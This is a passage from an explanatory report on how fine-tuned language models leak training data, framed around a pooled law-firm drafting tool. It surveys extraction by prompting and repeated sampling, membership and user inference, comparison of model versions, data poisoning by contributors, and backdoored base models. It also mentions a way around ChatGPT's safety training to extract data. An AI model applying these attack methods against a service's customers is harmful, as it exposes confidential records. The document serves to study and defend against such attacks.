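Firm C, which is suing Firm A's client, knows enough about the settlement to type the opening of a plausible clause and let the tool continue it. Researchers usually give the attacker more help. By convention, they prompt the model with 50 tokens of a training record and check whether it writes the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

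Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested an attack much like Firm C's. They trained LoRA adapters for two small models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose internal messages are public. The training data combined 14,500 ordinary messages with 2,000 that contained a phone number. Of those 2,000, 1,000 appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four and five times respectively. After three passes over the data, the team entered the text that came before each number and let the model continue, picking the most likely token at each step. An attempt succeeded only if the model got every digit right.

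| Model | Message appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

These are high rates for small models with adapters, and the attack requires only generated text. But the attacker in the test had the true preceding text, which Firm C would have to guess. The phone numbers were also presumably part of the text the models learned to write, unlike the names in the German hospital letters.

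Firm C might instead have a redacted copy of the agreement, for example from a court file. Wang and Asokan studied this case in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026). Diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 Enron messages and blanked out email addresses and phone numbers. The models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of these details when given the text on both sides of the blank as when given only the text before it.

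An ordinary model is no safer, even though it can't fill a blank directly. An attacker can have it generate candidates from the text before the blank, insert each one, and keep the one that makes the whole passage most probable. In Wang and Asokan's comparison, one diffusion model recovered 40.5% of email addresses from redacted text. An ordinary model of similar size recovered 35.9% when the attacker used only the text before the blank, and more than the diffusion model when the attacker also used the text after it.

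An attacker who knows only the subject area can still prompt the model with a topic and see what it produces. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), prompts that name a topic worked better than prompts that supply opening words in nearly every combination of model and data. In one case, topic prompts extracted near-verbatim text at a rate of 1.19% from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, even though no one had tampered with the training data. Such prompts would suit a competitor that wants any firm's drafting more than they would suit Firm C, which wants one particular number.

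### Asking many times

Most products sample tokens at random instead of decoding greedily, so the same request produces different drafts. A figure that never appears under greedy decoding can appear in one draft out of many.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding matched a 50-token training passage for 36 tokens. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the passage and never returned to it. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

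If one draft contains a secret with probability *p*, then *n* independent drafts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and an attacker who wants this chance to be at least *q* needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*)

Suppose the tool writes the settlement figure in 0.1% of drafts. Firm C would need 693 drafts for an even chance of seeing it at least once (log 0.5 / log 0.999 = 692.8), and 2,302 for a 90% chance. If its subscription allows 50 drafts a day, Firm C can generate 693 in two weeks.

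Hayes and colleagues applied the formula to Pythia models, using 10,000 Enron emails from the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from the model with 2.8 billion weights, but an attacker with unlimited queries could extract 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

With that many attempts, a model might produce the right text by luck. To check this, the team ran the same test on emails that the 2.8-billion-weight model had not trained on. With 500,000 queries per passage, 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced. Luck therefore explains little of the result, although some of the gap may reflect a difference in style, because the unseen emails came from a collection for testing spam filters.

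Greedy tests can also overstate the danger from someone who queries the model only a few times. For the same model, it took more than 17 samples per passage before the number of passages with at least an even chance of extraction matched the number extracted by greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues therefore mention limiting the number of queries as a possible defense.

Such limits do less to prevent accidental leaks, because each customer makes few requests but the same weights answer all of them. Suppose the other 39 firms each draft ten settlements a week. Together they pass 693 drafts in under two weeks. At an average probability of 0.1% per draft, the figure would appear in about 20 of the 19,500 drafts they produce in a 50-week year. That probability is probably too high for drafts that mention neither the parties nor the year. At one in 100,000, the chance that any of the 39 firms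 sees the figure within the year is about 18%. But the archive contains other secrets too. If the weights held 1,000 secrets that each appeared at this lower rate, they would still appear about 195 times a year in other firms' drafts.

### Choosing among the candidates

Firm C's 693 drafts might contain hundreds of different settlement amounts, with the true one appearing only once. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone or credit card number by other means. Firm C has no such check for a confidential settlement, so it needs another way to tell the true amount from the invented ones.

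In generate-and-rank extraction, the attacker has the model produce many continuations of the same prefix, scores each one for signs that the text was in the training data, and keeps the highest-scoring. The scoring is a form of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a given record.

The simplest score is the probability that the model gives the text. Its weakness is that boilerplate also scores high, whether or not the model trained on that particular copy. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by asking how much better one hypothesis explains the model's behavior than the other:

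Λ(*x*) = P(observed score | *x* in the training data) / P(observed score | *x* not in the training data)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model was trained on the record *x*. To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker trains many models of its own, some with *x* and some without it. This requires a lot of computation and similar data.

With a fine-tuned model there is a cheaper approximation, because the base model serves as the version that never trained on the record. The attacker computes

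log *p*(*x* | fine-tuned model) − log *p*(*x* | base model)

In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of the settlement figure from about 0.003 to 0.76, more than a 200-fold increase. Boilerplate that the original and fine-tuned models predict equally well scores zero.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) builds on this comparison. Its attack requires no training and runs each text once through the fine-tuned model and once through the base model. It focuses on tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict, because both models usually give a high probability to tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts correctly. The attack beat earlier methods on most of the models and data sets tested.

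More elaborate ways of scoring a model's continuations add little to extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 continuations for each of 1,000 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Choosing the most probable continuation gave the exact text for 50.8% of the passages, and the best of ten more elaborate scores raised this to only 51.3%. When the true continuation is among those generated, the model has usually already given it the highest probability. The benchmark's designers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract, so an attacker should expect to fail more often on other text.

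Scoring helps more when the attacker has to decide whether the winning continuation is correct. In the same experiment, with the threshold set to accept 5% of the wrong winners, plain probability identified 37.2% of the correct ones. A score that compares the continuation's probability with and without its prefix identified 40.9%.

Plain probability was already a good way to tell correct Enron phone numbers from incorrect ones. For both fine-tuned models, it ranked a correct number above an incorrect one about 91% of the time. The best alternative scores did so 90.8% of the time for Llama and 92.7% for Qwen, and the best one for Qwen did worse than plain probability on Llama.

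All of these scores require token probabilities, which output-only access doesn't provide. Many services return them. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) found that 13 of 14 companies selling access to models either supplied token probabilities or planned to. But the maker of a drafting tool has no reason to pass them on to law firms.

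If Firm C can't see the model's probabilities, it can estimate them by generating many drafts and counting how often each figure appears. A figure with a probability of 0.76 would appear in about 760 of 1,000 drafts and stand out. One with a probability of 0.02 would appear in about 20, perhaps less often than round sums such as $1 million. If the base model is public, Firm C could send it the same request and see which amounts are more common in the shared model's drafts.

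### Comparing two versions of the model

A provider that regularly updates its model gives customers a series of versions to compare. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, studied an attacker who can query a model before and after an update and see the probabilities from both. For a phrase of tokens *t*₁ … *t*ₙ, they defined the differential score as

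DS = Σ [*p*ₙₑw(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) − *p*ₒₗd(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)]

Each token adds to the differential score the amount by which the update raised its probability. In the settlement example, the four tokens of "3.8 million" rose from 0.12, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.70 to 0.90, 0.97, 0.88 and 0.99. Their score is 0.78 + 0.57 + 0.78 + 0.29 = 2.42, out of a possible 4. Common phrases score low because the old model already predicted them.

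The attacker doesn't need to know the phrase in advance. A search program starts with single tokens, extends the most promising ones by every possible next token, keeps the highest-scoring extensions and repeats. In one test, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 extra messages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase occurred six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. It wasn't among the top 10,000 results of a search that used only the updated model.

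Their models were tiny by current standards, but their conclusions still apply. Suppose Firm A leaves the service and has its documents deleted, and the provider retrains the model without them. Anyone who can still query both versions can look for Firm A's data in the differences between them, which makes the settlement easier to find than it was before the deletion.

Adding harmless text to the update hid very little. A planted five-word phrase kept a differential score of about 3.0 out of 5 even when the team retrained the model with twice as much Reddit text. When they continued training the old model instead of starting over, the score rose to between 3.3 and 3.6. A further round of training on other public text reduced it to 0.26. But Wang and Asokan found that another stage of fine-tuning did not remove what their models had memorized earlier, so later training is not a dependable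 remedy. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had more success restricting access and returning only some of the model's predictions, which weakened the attack without making the model less useful.

Fine-tuning a public model creates the same kind of pair, because anyone can download the "before" version. Li and Wang used this to extract records from fully fine-tuned models. Their attacker knows part of a training example, such as a quarter of the words in the instruction, and wants the response. One wrong token early in the output tends to make the rest wrong too, so their method looks for points where the output could branch, follows the branches in both models, and favors those that seem to come from the fine-tuning. On average, it improved reconstruction by 9.96% over simply prompting the fine-tuned model, a modest gain for an attacker who already has both models and part of the example. Li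 and Wang did not test adapters.

More recent comparisons recover the subject of the fine-tuning data more easily than individual records. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models over ordinary text and ranks the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the numbers the two models compute internally on the first few tokens of random text. The differences indicate the subject, and amplifying them and adding them back to the model makes it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. This second method requires the weights, so Firm C couldn't use it.

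### Extraction from finished assistants

Providers train assistants to refuse requests for private information. This makes refusals more likely for requests like those in the training examples, but it doesn't remove memorized records from the weights, so a different prompt can still extract them. Al Sahili and colleagues recount that researchers led by Nasr extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and found a way around ChatGPT's safety training that made it reproduce more training data. The chat format can also hide memorized text. Satvaty and colleagues measured much less memorization when they placed the prefix inside that format, although the weights were identical.

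Refusals also do little to prevent accidental leaks. A lawyer at Firm B who asks for a settlement clause is making a legitimate request, which the tool is supposed to answer.

A model can reproduce the examples used to turn it from a base model into an assistant. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, including 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. They gave the version with 13 billion weights only the formatting that opens a user's turn and let it write. That formatting appears only in the late stages of training, so the model tended to produce questions and answers like those in the late-stage data. For each output, they then looked for the most similar training example.

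The outputs contained almost no copies when judged by wording. Barbero and colleagues then compared meanings, using a second model that represents each text as a list of numbers. They conservatively estimated that matching by wording had missed at least nine in ten of the memorized examples. They also fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of the extracted examples. It scored 60.5% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.3% for the same model fine-tuned on the original data, but it was much worse at following precise instructions.

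Comparing meaning is the right test for a firm worried about a rival training on its work, but it is less suitable for Firm A's secret. In one of the published matches, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its solution but changed every wrong answer option. The output scored 0.986 against the original for meaning and 0.699 for wording. A reproduced settlement agreement could score just as high for meaning and still state the wrong amount.

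Barbero and colleagues also recovered exact questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Some of these questions had become about a million times more probable during that training, and they could not explain the increase. Tan and colleagues' reinforcement-trained adapter failed to store planted secrets, but those secrets were in the answers, not the questions, so the two results don't conflict. Still, reinforcement learning looks less safe than that experiment alone suggested.

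The extraction method works only on open models, where the user controls the formatting. A customer of the drafting tool sends requests through the provider's software, which adds the formatting. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might be able to imitate the formatting, but did not test this.

### How much the prompts give away

Some researchers doubt that extraction rates measure memorization. If a prompt contains "John Smith" and the model continues with john.smith@gmail.com, it may have followed a common pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in 32 languages with models whose training data are public. For each email address or phone number, the researchers found the longest piece that already appeared in the prompt and calculated what share of the full address or number it made up.

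Luo and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained an average of 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number, compared with 50% and 18% in the failures. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When they counted only prompts that contained less than half of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero. The models could also complete details they had never trained on if the prompt contained strong enough cues.

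This is a serious objection to the Enron results. Business emails often end with a signature that lists several similar numbers, and an employee's number may recur in other messages in the training set. The emails have also been public for years, so the base models may have trained on them, and Al Sahili and colleagues report success rates only for the fine-tuned models. Some of the successes behind the 33.5% and 44.8% rates for numbers that appeared once could come from any of these sources.

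But cues can't easily explain why success rose to 73.6% and 94.4% with repetition. Unless the messages that appeared five times contained much better cues, the additional 40 to 50 percentage points came from training. Luo and colleagues studied original training on a very large collection of web pages, where a single phone number has far less influence than it does in three passes over fewer than 20,000 emails. They don't claim that their result covers fine-tuning.

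Firm A's figure is also harder to guess from the prompt than most of the details in these tests. An email address often repeats its owner's name, but "$3.8 million" has nothing in common with the names of the parties or the year. A model could still guess the amount, as the base model did about once in 300 attempts in the earlier example. But if the fine-tuned tool writes it in a large share of drafts and the base model almost never does when given the same prompt, the prompt can't be the source.

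## When a customer also contributes training data

In pooled fine-tuning, Firm C's archive also goes into the shared model, so Firm C can choose uploads that make the model leak more of the other firms' training data. This is a form of poisoning, which means contributing training data designed to change what the trained model does.

### Wrong endings that expose the right one

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding text to a training set can help someone extract other people's entries from the model. They planted a six-digit secret in about three million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker then ranked all million possible numbers using the probabilities the model gave them. The attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the secret without poisoning, and 230 after adding 64 poisoned passages to the training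 set.

Tramèr and colleagues added training examples that repeated the words leading up to the secret number and followed them with meaningless endings. This lowers the model's confidence in every plausible number after those words, so the increase caused by the victim's own record stands out more. Uploading copies of a suspected number would not work, because the model would memorize it whether or not the victim's record contained it.

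In the version that needed 230 guesses, the attacker also chose the text in front of the secret, which Firm C could hardly do. The wrong endings alone made guessing about three and a half times easier. In both versions, the attacker needs access to token probabilities.

The same team tested a case closer to pooling, in which two parties such as hospitals combine their data and one is dishonest. In an image recognition task, the dishonest party mislabeled its entire half of the data. It could then identify half of the other party's records as training data while wrongly flagging 3% of records from outside the training set. Without the mislabeling, it would have wrongly flagged 24% to identify the same share.

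### Teaching a model what to memorize

*Combing for Credentials* (2022) applied the idea to a model that suggests replies to messages. The attacker contributed messages paired with replies that contained dummy passwords. After training, a similar message made the model list passwords, which could differ from the dummies.

In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that fine-tunes a model on its employees' emails. One employee contributes a few dozen harmless-looking sentences that end in invented numbers, without knowing the real number they want to extract or the exact text around it. Training on these sentences teaches the model to memorize numbers in that position, so it then memorizes a real one that appears only once or twice.

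In the main experiments, the secret had 12 digits and appeared twice in the training data. With 50 poisoned sentences on random subjects, a model with 2.8 billion weights produced all 12 digits in about 10% of training runs. The attack succeeded in 40% of runs when the attacker knew that a personal biography would precede the secret and used a biography of Alexander Hamilton as the poison. Without poisoning, the attack never succeeded.

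The timing favored the attacker. The poison had to come before the secret in training, and the attacker could query the model right after it had trained on the secret. Another 1,000 training steps on other data reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) revisits Tramèr and colleagues' mechanism with larger models. The attacker knows the format of a record, such as a form with a Social Security number, and contributes decoy records in that format with other numbers. The attacker crafts the decoys so that ordinary training makes their numbers less probable, leaving the true number as the only likely one.

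They tested this on 100 made-up secrets in three Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA. Without poisoning, no secret had a probability above 0.1. With poisoning, 98% to 100% of the secrets had a probability above 0.5, so an attacker would need about two attempts for each. In six smaller, fully fine-tuned models, only 54% to 76% of the secrets reached that level, so LoRA no longer had its usual advantage.

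This attack is resource-intensive. It took 100 crafted records per secret, 20 passes over the data and a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target. In a test on one secret, 50 records raised the secret's probability only to 0.09.

Al Mamun and colleagues also say they can get around differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model. Their evidence is thin. They tested one secret number in one small model, with an attacker who could alter the training procedure. The true number ranked first only when the team added so little noise that the limit was infinite, which guarantees nothing. It ranked outside the top five whenever the limit was finite.

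### Poisoning with output-only access

Most of these attacks target a secret whose form the attacker knows. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea instead studied an attacker who wants as much of the other contributors' data as possible and sees only generated text. The provider fine-tunes an untampered base model on questions and answers from the public. The attacker supplies about 2% of these records and knows the model's subject area but not which base model the provider uses.

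The attacker submits ordinary questions with their answers. For each question, the attacker also submits an exchange in which someone asks for a question on that topic and is given that exact question. Training on these exchanges teaches the model to reproduce questions from its training data when asked for one by topic, including questions that other people contributed.

In a harder version of this attack, the attacker can only chat with a model the provider hosts, and the provider later trains on the logs. The attacker controls the requests but not the replies.

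Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion weights for three passes on 5,040 honest records and 50 to 200 poisoned ones. OpenMathInstruct contains mathematics questions, and AceReason contains mathematics and coding questions. After training, the attacker requested questions on a long list of topics, about 100 times per topic on average. A training question counted as extracted if at least one output matched it almost word for word. The table gives the percentage of other people's questions extracted. The last two columns show results with 100 poisoned records.

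| Data and model | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attacker only chats | Attacker submits records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1.84 | 2.96 | 6.48 |
| OpenMathInstruct, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| OpenMathInstruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.46 | 1.85 | 2.75 | 4.47 |
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 2.38 | 3.49 | 8.44 |
| AceReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 1.19 | 1.86 | 1.28 |
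| AceReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.90 | 2.14 | 6.07 |
| AceReason, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.87 | 5.53 |
| AceReason, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.26 | 1.84 | 2.76 | 2.59 |

For the largest model on OpenMathInstruct, poisoning raised the number of extracted questions from about 120 to about 425. Other gains were much smaller, and Llama showed almost no gain on one data set but a threefold increase on the other. Chatting alone was usually less effective than submitting records. One likely reason is that the submitted questions came from the same data set as the victims' questions, so they resembled the victims' data unusually closely.

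Increasing the number of poisoned records from 50 to 200 raised the share of questions extracted from the largest model only modestly, from 8.84% to 11.3%. Making more queries was much more effective. With ten times as many, the attacker extracted 19.31% of the OpenMathInstruct questions from the smaller Qwen model.

Enlarging the pool of training data may not dilute the poison. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of poisoned records at 100 and increased the fine-tuning set from 2,500 to 10,000 records. The extraction rate for the smaller Qwen model on OpenMathInstruct stayed between 6.48% and 7.51%, so the same 100 records exposed about 170 questions in the small pool and about 750 in the large one. Without poisoning, the rate in the largest pool was 0.90%.

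The provider can reduce this leakage by computing the training loss only on the responses. This lowered extraction from 6.48% to 1.70% for the smaller Qwen model on OpenMathInstruct, and from 6.07% to 0.77% for Llama on AceReason. Poisoning then raised extraction by at most about half a percentage point. But this method protects only customers' inputs. The drafting tool's finished agreements, including their settlement figures, are responses, so it doesn't protect them.

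### What filters catch

Furukawa and Oprea also tested whether a provider could screen out the poison before training. They mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 honest OpenMathInstruct records and tried three programs that look for unusual text, along with a language model acting as judge. They scored each filter by

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of flagged records that really are poisoned, and *R* is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

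The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, with 36.9% precision and 38.8% recall. At that recall, about 61 of 100 poisoned records would still reach training, and 50 had been enough to extract 8.84% of the questions from the largest model. The judge had instructions to reject records that did not serve the task or that endangered confidentiality, and it caught 4.1% of the poisoned records. In five of the ten set-ups, the filter caught none.

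Poisoned records are hard to spot because each one is a sensible question or answer. Removing duplicates would not help much, since Panda and colleagues' attack still worked when every poisoned sentence was different. A routine quality check would not detect the poisoning either, because Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned models performed almost as well as unpoisoned ones at their intended task.

However, these were general-purpose filters. A provider that knew about this attack could look for records in which the response is itself a question. Furukawa and Oprea did not test such a filter, or whether an attacker could evade one.

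### An attacker who supplies the base model

A provider that downloads its base model takes on a different risk, because someone may already have altered the model to make it leak customers' data. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who alters a sound public model and republishes it on a site such as Hugging Face, where any registered user can post one. The alteration makes the model bad at predicting distorted versions of the records the attacker expects the victim to use. Fine-tuning then fits the real records too closely.

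Rashid and colleagues limited the alteration so that the model still worked normally. They report more leakage in almost all their tests, which included both adapters and full fine-tuning. But in their default setup for extracting a record, the attacker already had the first fifth of its text.

The original developer of a model could also be the attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the creator of an open model can train a backdoor into it, which is a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. The creator can later extract other companies' fine-tuning data just by querying their fine-tuned versions of the model.

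Furukawa and Oprea compared this backdoor with their own attack. The creator of the base model had far more control and devoted about 49% of the data for one stage of its training to the backdoor. The contributor with 2% of the fine-tuning data still extracted more questions in all eight combinations in the table above. In four of them, the backdoored model leaked less than a model without the backdoor.

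They ran this comparison on the kind of data their own attack was designed for, so they also tried Finance Alpaca, a dataset the backdoor's inventors had used. The contributor again extracted more than the creator. But for both Qwen models, more questions could be extracted near-verbatim after ordinary fine-tuning, with no attack, than with either attack.

A provider can remove most of this risk by getting the base model directly from a developer it trusts. It can't restrict training data to trusted sources in the same way, because the purpose of pooling is to train on customers' uploads.

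### From mathematics questions to settlement agreements

All of these experiments used public data or made-up secrets. In one respect, business customers are better placed to attack than members of the public. In a pool of 40 firms, the average firm supplies 2.5% of the data, which is more than Furukawa and Oprea's attacker supplied, and the provider expects the upload.

But Firm C uploads agreements, which the provider's engineers turn into pairs of requests and responses. Furukawa and Oprea's main attack requires the attacker to write both halves of a pair. Firm C would be closer to the attacker who can only chat with the model, and only if the provider also trains on its chat logs. This kind of poison may also change a drafting tool less, since the tool's ordinary training already consists of writing documents on request.

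Like a match by meaning, a near-verbatim match can fail to reproduce the secret. One output that counted as near-verbatim reproduced a long coding problem but changed the search word and the answer in one of its examples.

To get the right settlement amount, Firm C would need something like Al Mamun and colleagues' attack, with perhaps 100 fake agreements that closely imitate the one it wants. Anyone who looked through the upload would notice a hundred settlements of the same dispute. The biographies Panda and colleagues used would attract less attention, but their attack worked on numbers the model had seen shortly before.

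Even a rival that wants to learn how other firms draft in general, rather than an exact amount, may gain little from poisoning. Furukawa and Oprea took the extracted OpenMathInstruct questions most similar to the real ones and trained copies of the smaller Qwen model on them, along with the target model's answers. The copy scored 30.3 for similarity to reference answers without poisoning and 31.0 with it, while the target scored 32.5.

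The models in these experiments were small by current standards, but the results don't show that larger models are safer. In Panda and colleagues' tests, attack success rose with model size from 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. Furukawa and Oprea found no steady trend between 7 and 14 billion.

How much a contributor can do depends mostly on what the provider accepts. The provider Furukawa and Oprea describe takes records from strangers and trains on nearly all of them. A provider with 40 law firms as customers has a contract with each and knows which firm uploaded which file. It can write the training requests itself, keep chat logs out of the training data and examine each firm's upload as a whole. A hundred similar fakes are much easier to spot together in one upload than one at a time among thousands of other records.

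## What can leak when no text is copied

A drafting tool could reveal a lot about Firm A without writing "$3.8 million". Its outputs might show that Firm A's documents were in the training data, which would matter to a client who had forbidden the firm to share its papers. They might reveal an aggregate fact, such as the share of employment settlements in the archive that involve harassment claims. They might also paraphrase a confidential fact, for example that the client "settled for a little under four million".

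The tool could also pass on a method. Suppose Firm A has spent years working out which concessions to offer an insurer, and in what order, to get an exclusion removed from a policy. If the tool starts recommending the same concessions in the same order to Firm B, Firm A loses its advantage even though Firm B never sees its files.

### Whether a firm's documents were used

Membership inference for a single record requires a copy of that record. A client who suspects Firm A of uploading the client's files may have only other documents the firm has written, such as letters and court filings. User inference can use these instead. It tests whether fine-tuning made the model better at predicting a contributor's writing in general, including documents that were never in the training data.

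Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, were the first to try this on large language models. For *m* samples *x*₁ … *x*ₘ of somebody's writing, they computed

score = (1/*m*) Σ log [*p*(*x*ᵢ | fine-tuned model) / *p*(*x*ᵢ | reference model)]

As with single records, the reference is usually the base model. A high score suggests that the model learned the person's names, sign-offs and favorite phrases during fine-tuning.

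The team fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on three collections and left some contributors out of each. They measured the attack's success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contributor who was included scores higher than one who was left out. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 88% for emails from 136 senders at Enron, 66% for articles from 2,839 news sites and 56% for comments by 5,194 Reddit users. With only one email per sender, the attacker still reached 73.2% on Enron.

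An inequality helps explain the differences. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the mix of its contributors' writing perfectly, and the reference model reproduced everyone's writing except one contributor's, that contributor's average score would satisfy

log α + KL < average score ≤ α × χ²

Here α is the contributor's share of the data, and KL and χ² are two measures of how far their writing differs from everyone else's. The lower bound holds because the mix gives any document at least α times the probability that the contributor's own style gives it. In a pool of 40 equal firms, α is 0.025 and log α is about −3.7, so Firm A's average score must be positive if its documents differ from the others' by more than 3.7 on the KL measure. Over a 1,000-token contract, that is less than 0.004 per token, a difference that a house style could easily produce. Real models fall short of this ideal, so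 the bound helps identify who is exposed but does not predict how well an attack will work.

By this reasoning, a law firm in a small pool resembles an Enron employee more than a Reddit user. Even a repeated phrase far shorter than the footers firms put on their letters makes a difference. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same ten tokens into all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUROC rose from 56% to 65%.

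The obvious remedies had limited success. Removing duplicate news articles lowered the AUROC from 65.7% to 59.1%. Stopping fine-tuning early hardly helped, because the attack on the news model reached 95% of its final strength after 5% of the fine-tuning. Limiting each news site to five articles reduced the AUROC for planted contributors from 77% to almost chance level, but a drafting tool trained on five agreements per firm would not be very useful. Differential privacy for individual emails reduced the Enron figure to between 64.7% and 67.9% and made the model markedly worse at predicting text.

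Kandpal and colleagues assume an attacker who can see token probabilities, which a suspicious client could not. The audit in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only generated text. The auditor has the model write samples without steering it toward a subject, then compares their meaning and wording with the data owner's documents. The auditor then uses a statistical test to judge whether the resemblance is too close for a model that never used the data.

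In the motivating example for a new audit, a company secretly fine-tunes a model on 7,000 conversations from an online clinic and claims to have used only synthetic ones. The usual membership inference score wrongly rated the synthetic conversations as more likely training data than the real ones, apparently because simple synthetic text is easier to predict. The new audit beat earlier methods on medical and legal data, even when the trainer had paraphrased the data or trained the final model on another model's outputs.

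This could help Firm A catch a provider that broke a promise not to train on its files, but it also makes it harder for the firm to keep its participation private. However, the clinic's data was the only real source in that example. In a pool of 40 firms, Firm A's habits would mix with those of 39 others that also write contracts.

### Aggregate facts about the data

Property inference estimates a statistic of the training data, such as the share of records with a certain feature. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested it on ChatDoctor, a collection of patient-doctor exchanges. They assembled nine sets of 6,500 exchanges, three each with 30%, 50% and 70% female patients, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set.

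The attacker then gave the model three opening lines, in each of which a patient greets the doctor and mentions a medical question. The model wrote 2,000 continuations of each. Another AI model labeled each text as concerning a female or a male patient, and the attacker discarded the unclear ones. The estimate was the female share of the remaining texts, averaged over the three openings. The table shows the average error of this estimate in percentage points.

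| Base model | Trained on whole exchange: 30% female | 50% | 70% | Trained on doctor's reply only: 30% female | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 1.73 | 2.64 | 3.28 | 36.52 | 15.45 | 1.45 |
| Pythia | 3.56 | 5.61 | 2.15 | 46.75 | 23.45 | 10.31 |
| Llama 3 | 0.61 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 23.64 | 5.79 | 14.01 |

The attack was accurate when the training loss covered the whole exchange, and 500 texts were enough to keep the error under two percentage points for Llama 3. Asking the model directly for the percentage worked poorly. Llama 3's answers were off by 18 points when the true figure was 30% and by 16 when it was 70%, little better than always answering 50%.

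The errors on the right are mostly much larger because the patient's sex usually appears in the patient's message, and a model trained only on the doctor's replies still invents patients much as its base model did. Llama 1 wrote about female patients 64.2% of the time before fine-tuning, so its small error at 70% is probably a coincidence. An attacker with similar data could do better by training at least 35 models with known proportions and learning how word frequencies change with the proportion. This method reduced Llama 1's error at 30% from 36.5 to 11.4 points.

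Leaving the inputs out of the penalty protects a fact much less when the responses also contain it. Huang, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned other models on 50,000 exchanges, 5.1% of which concerned mental disorders, a subject that both patient and doctor tend to mention. Their attack on Llama 3 estimated that share to within 0.6 percentage points after training on whole exchanges and 1.4 points after training on replies alone, compared with an error of 3.45 points on the base model. The attack did worse on childbirth, which had a true share of 10.6%, with errors of 4.6 and 7.7 points respectively for the two kinds of training. The drafting tool's responses are finished agreements, so facts about those agreements are more like the diagnoses, which tend to appear in the replies, than like the patient's sex.

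Pooling gives an individual firm some protection. If harassment claims made up half of Firm A's settlements instead of a tenth, their share in a pool of 40 equal firms would rise by only one percentage point, about the size of the attack's error. An attacker might get around this by asking for agreements in Firm A's format or with its office address. The ChatDoctor experiments don't test that, because the data wasn't divided among competing contributors.

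But some facts about the whole pool are valuable. If all 40 firms defend insurers, Firm C might ask the model for hundreds of settlements for one type of injury claim and work out what insurers usually pay. That estimate would not contain any single firm's secret, but it would weaken the negotiating position of every firm's clients.

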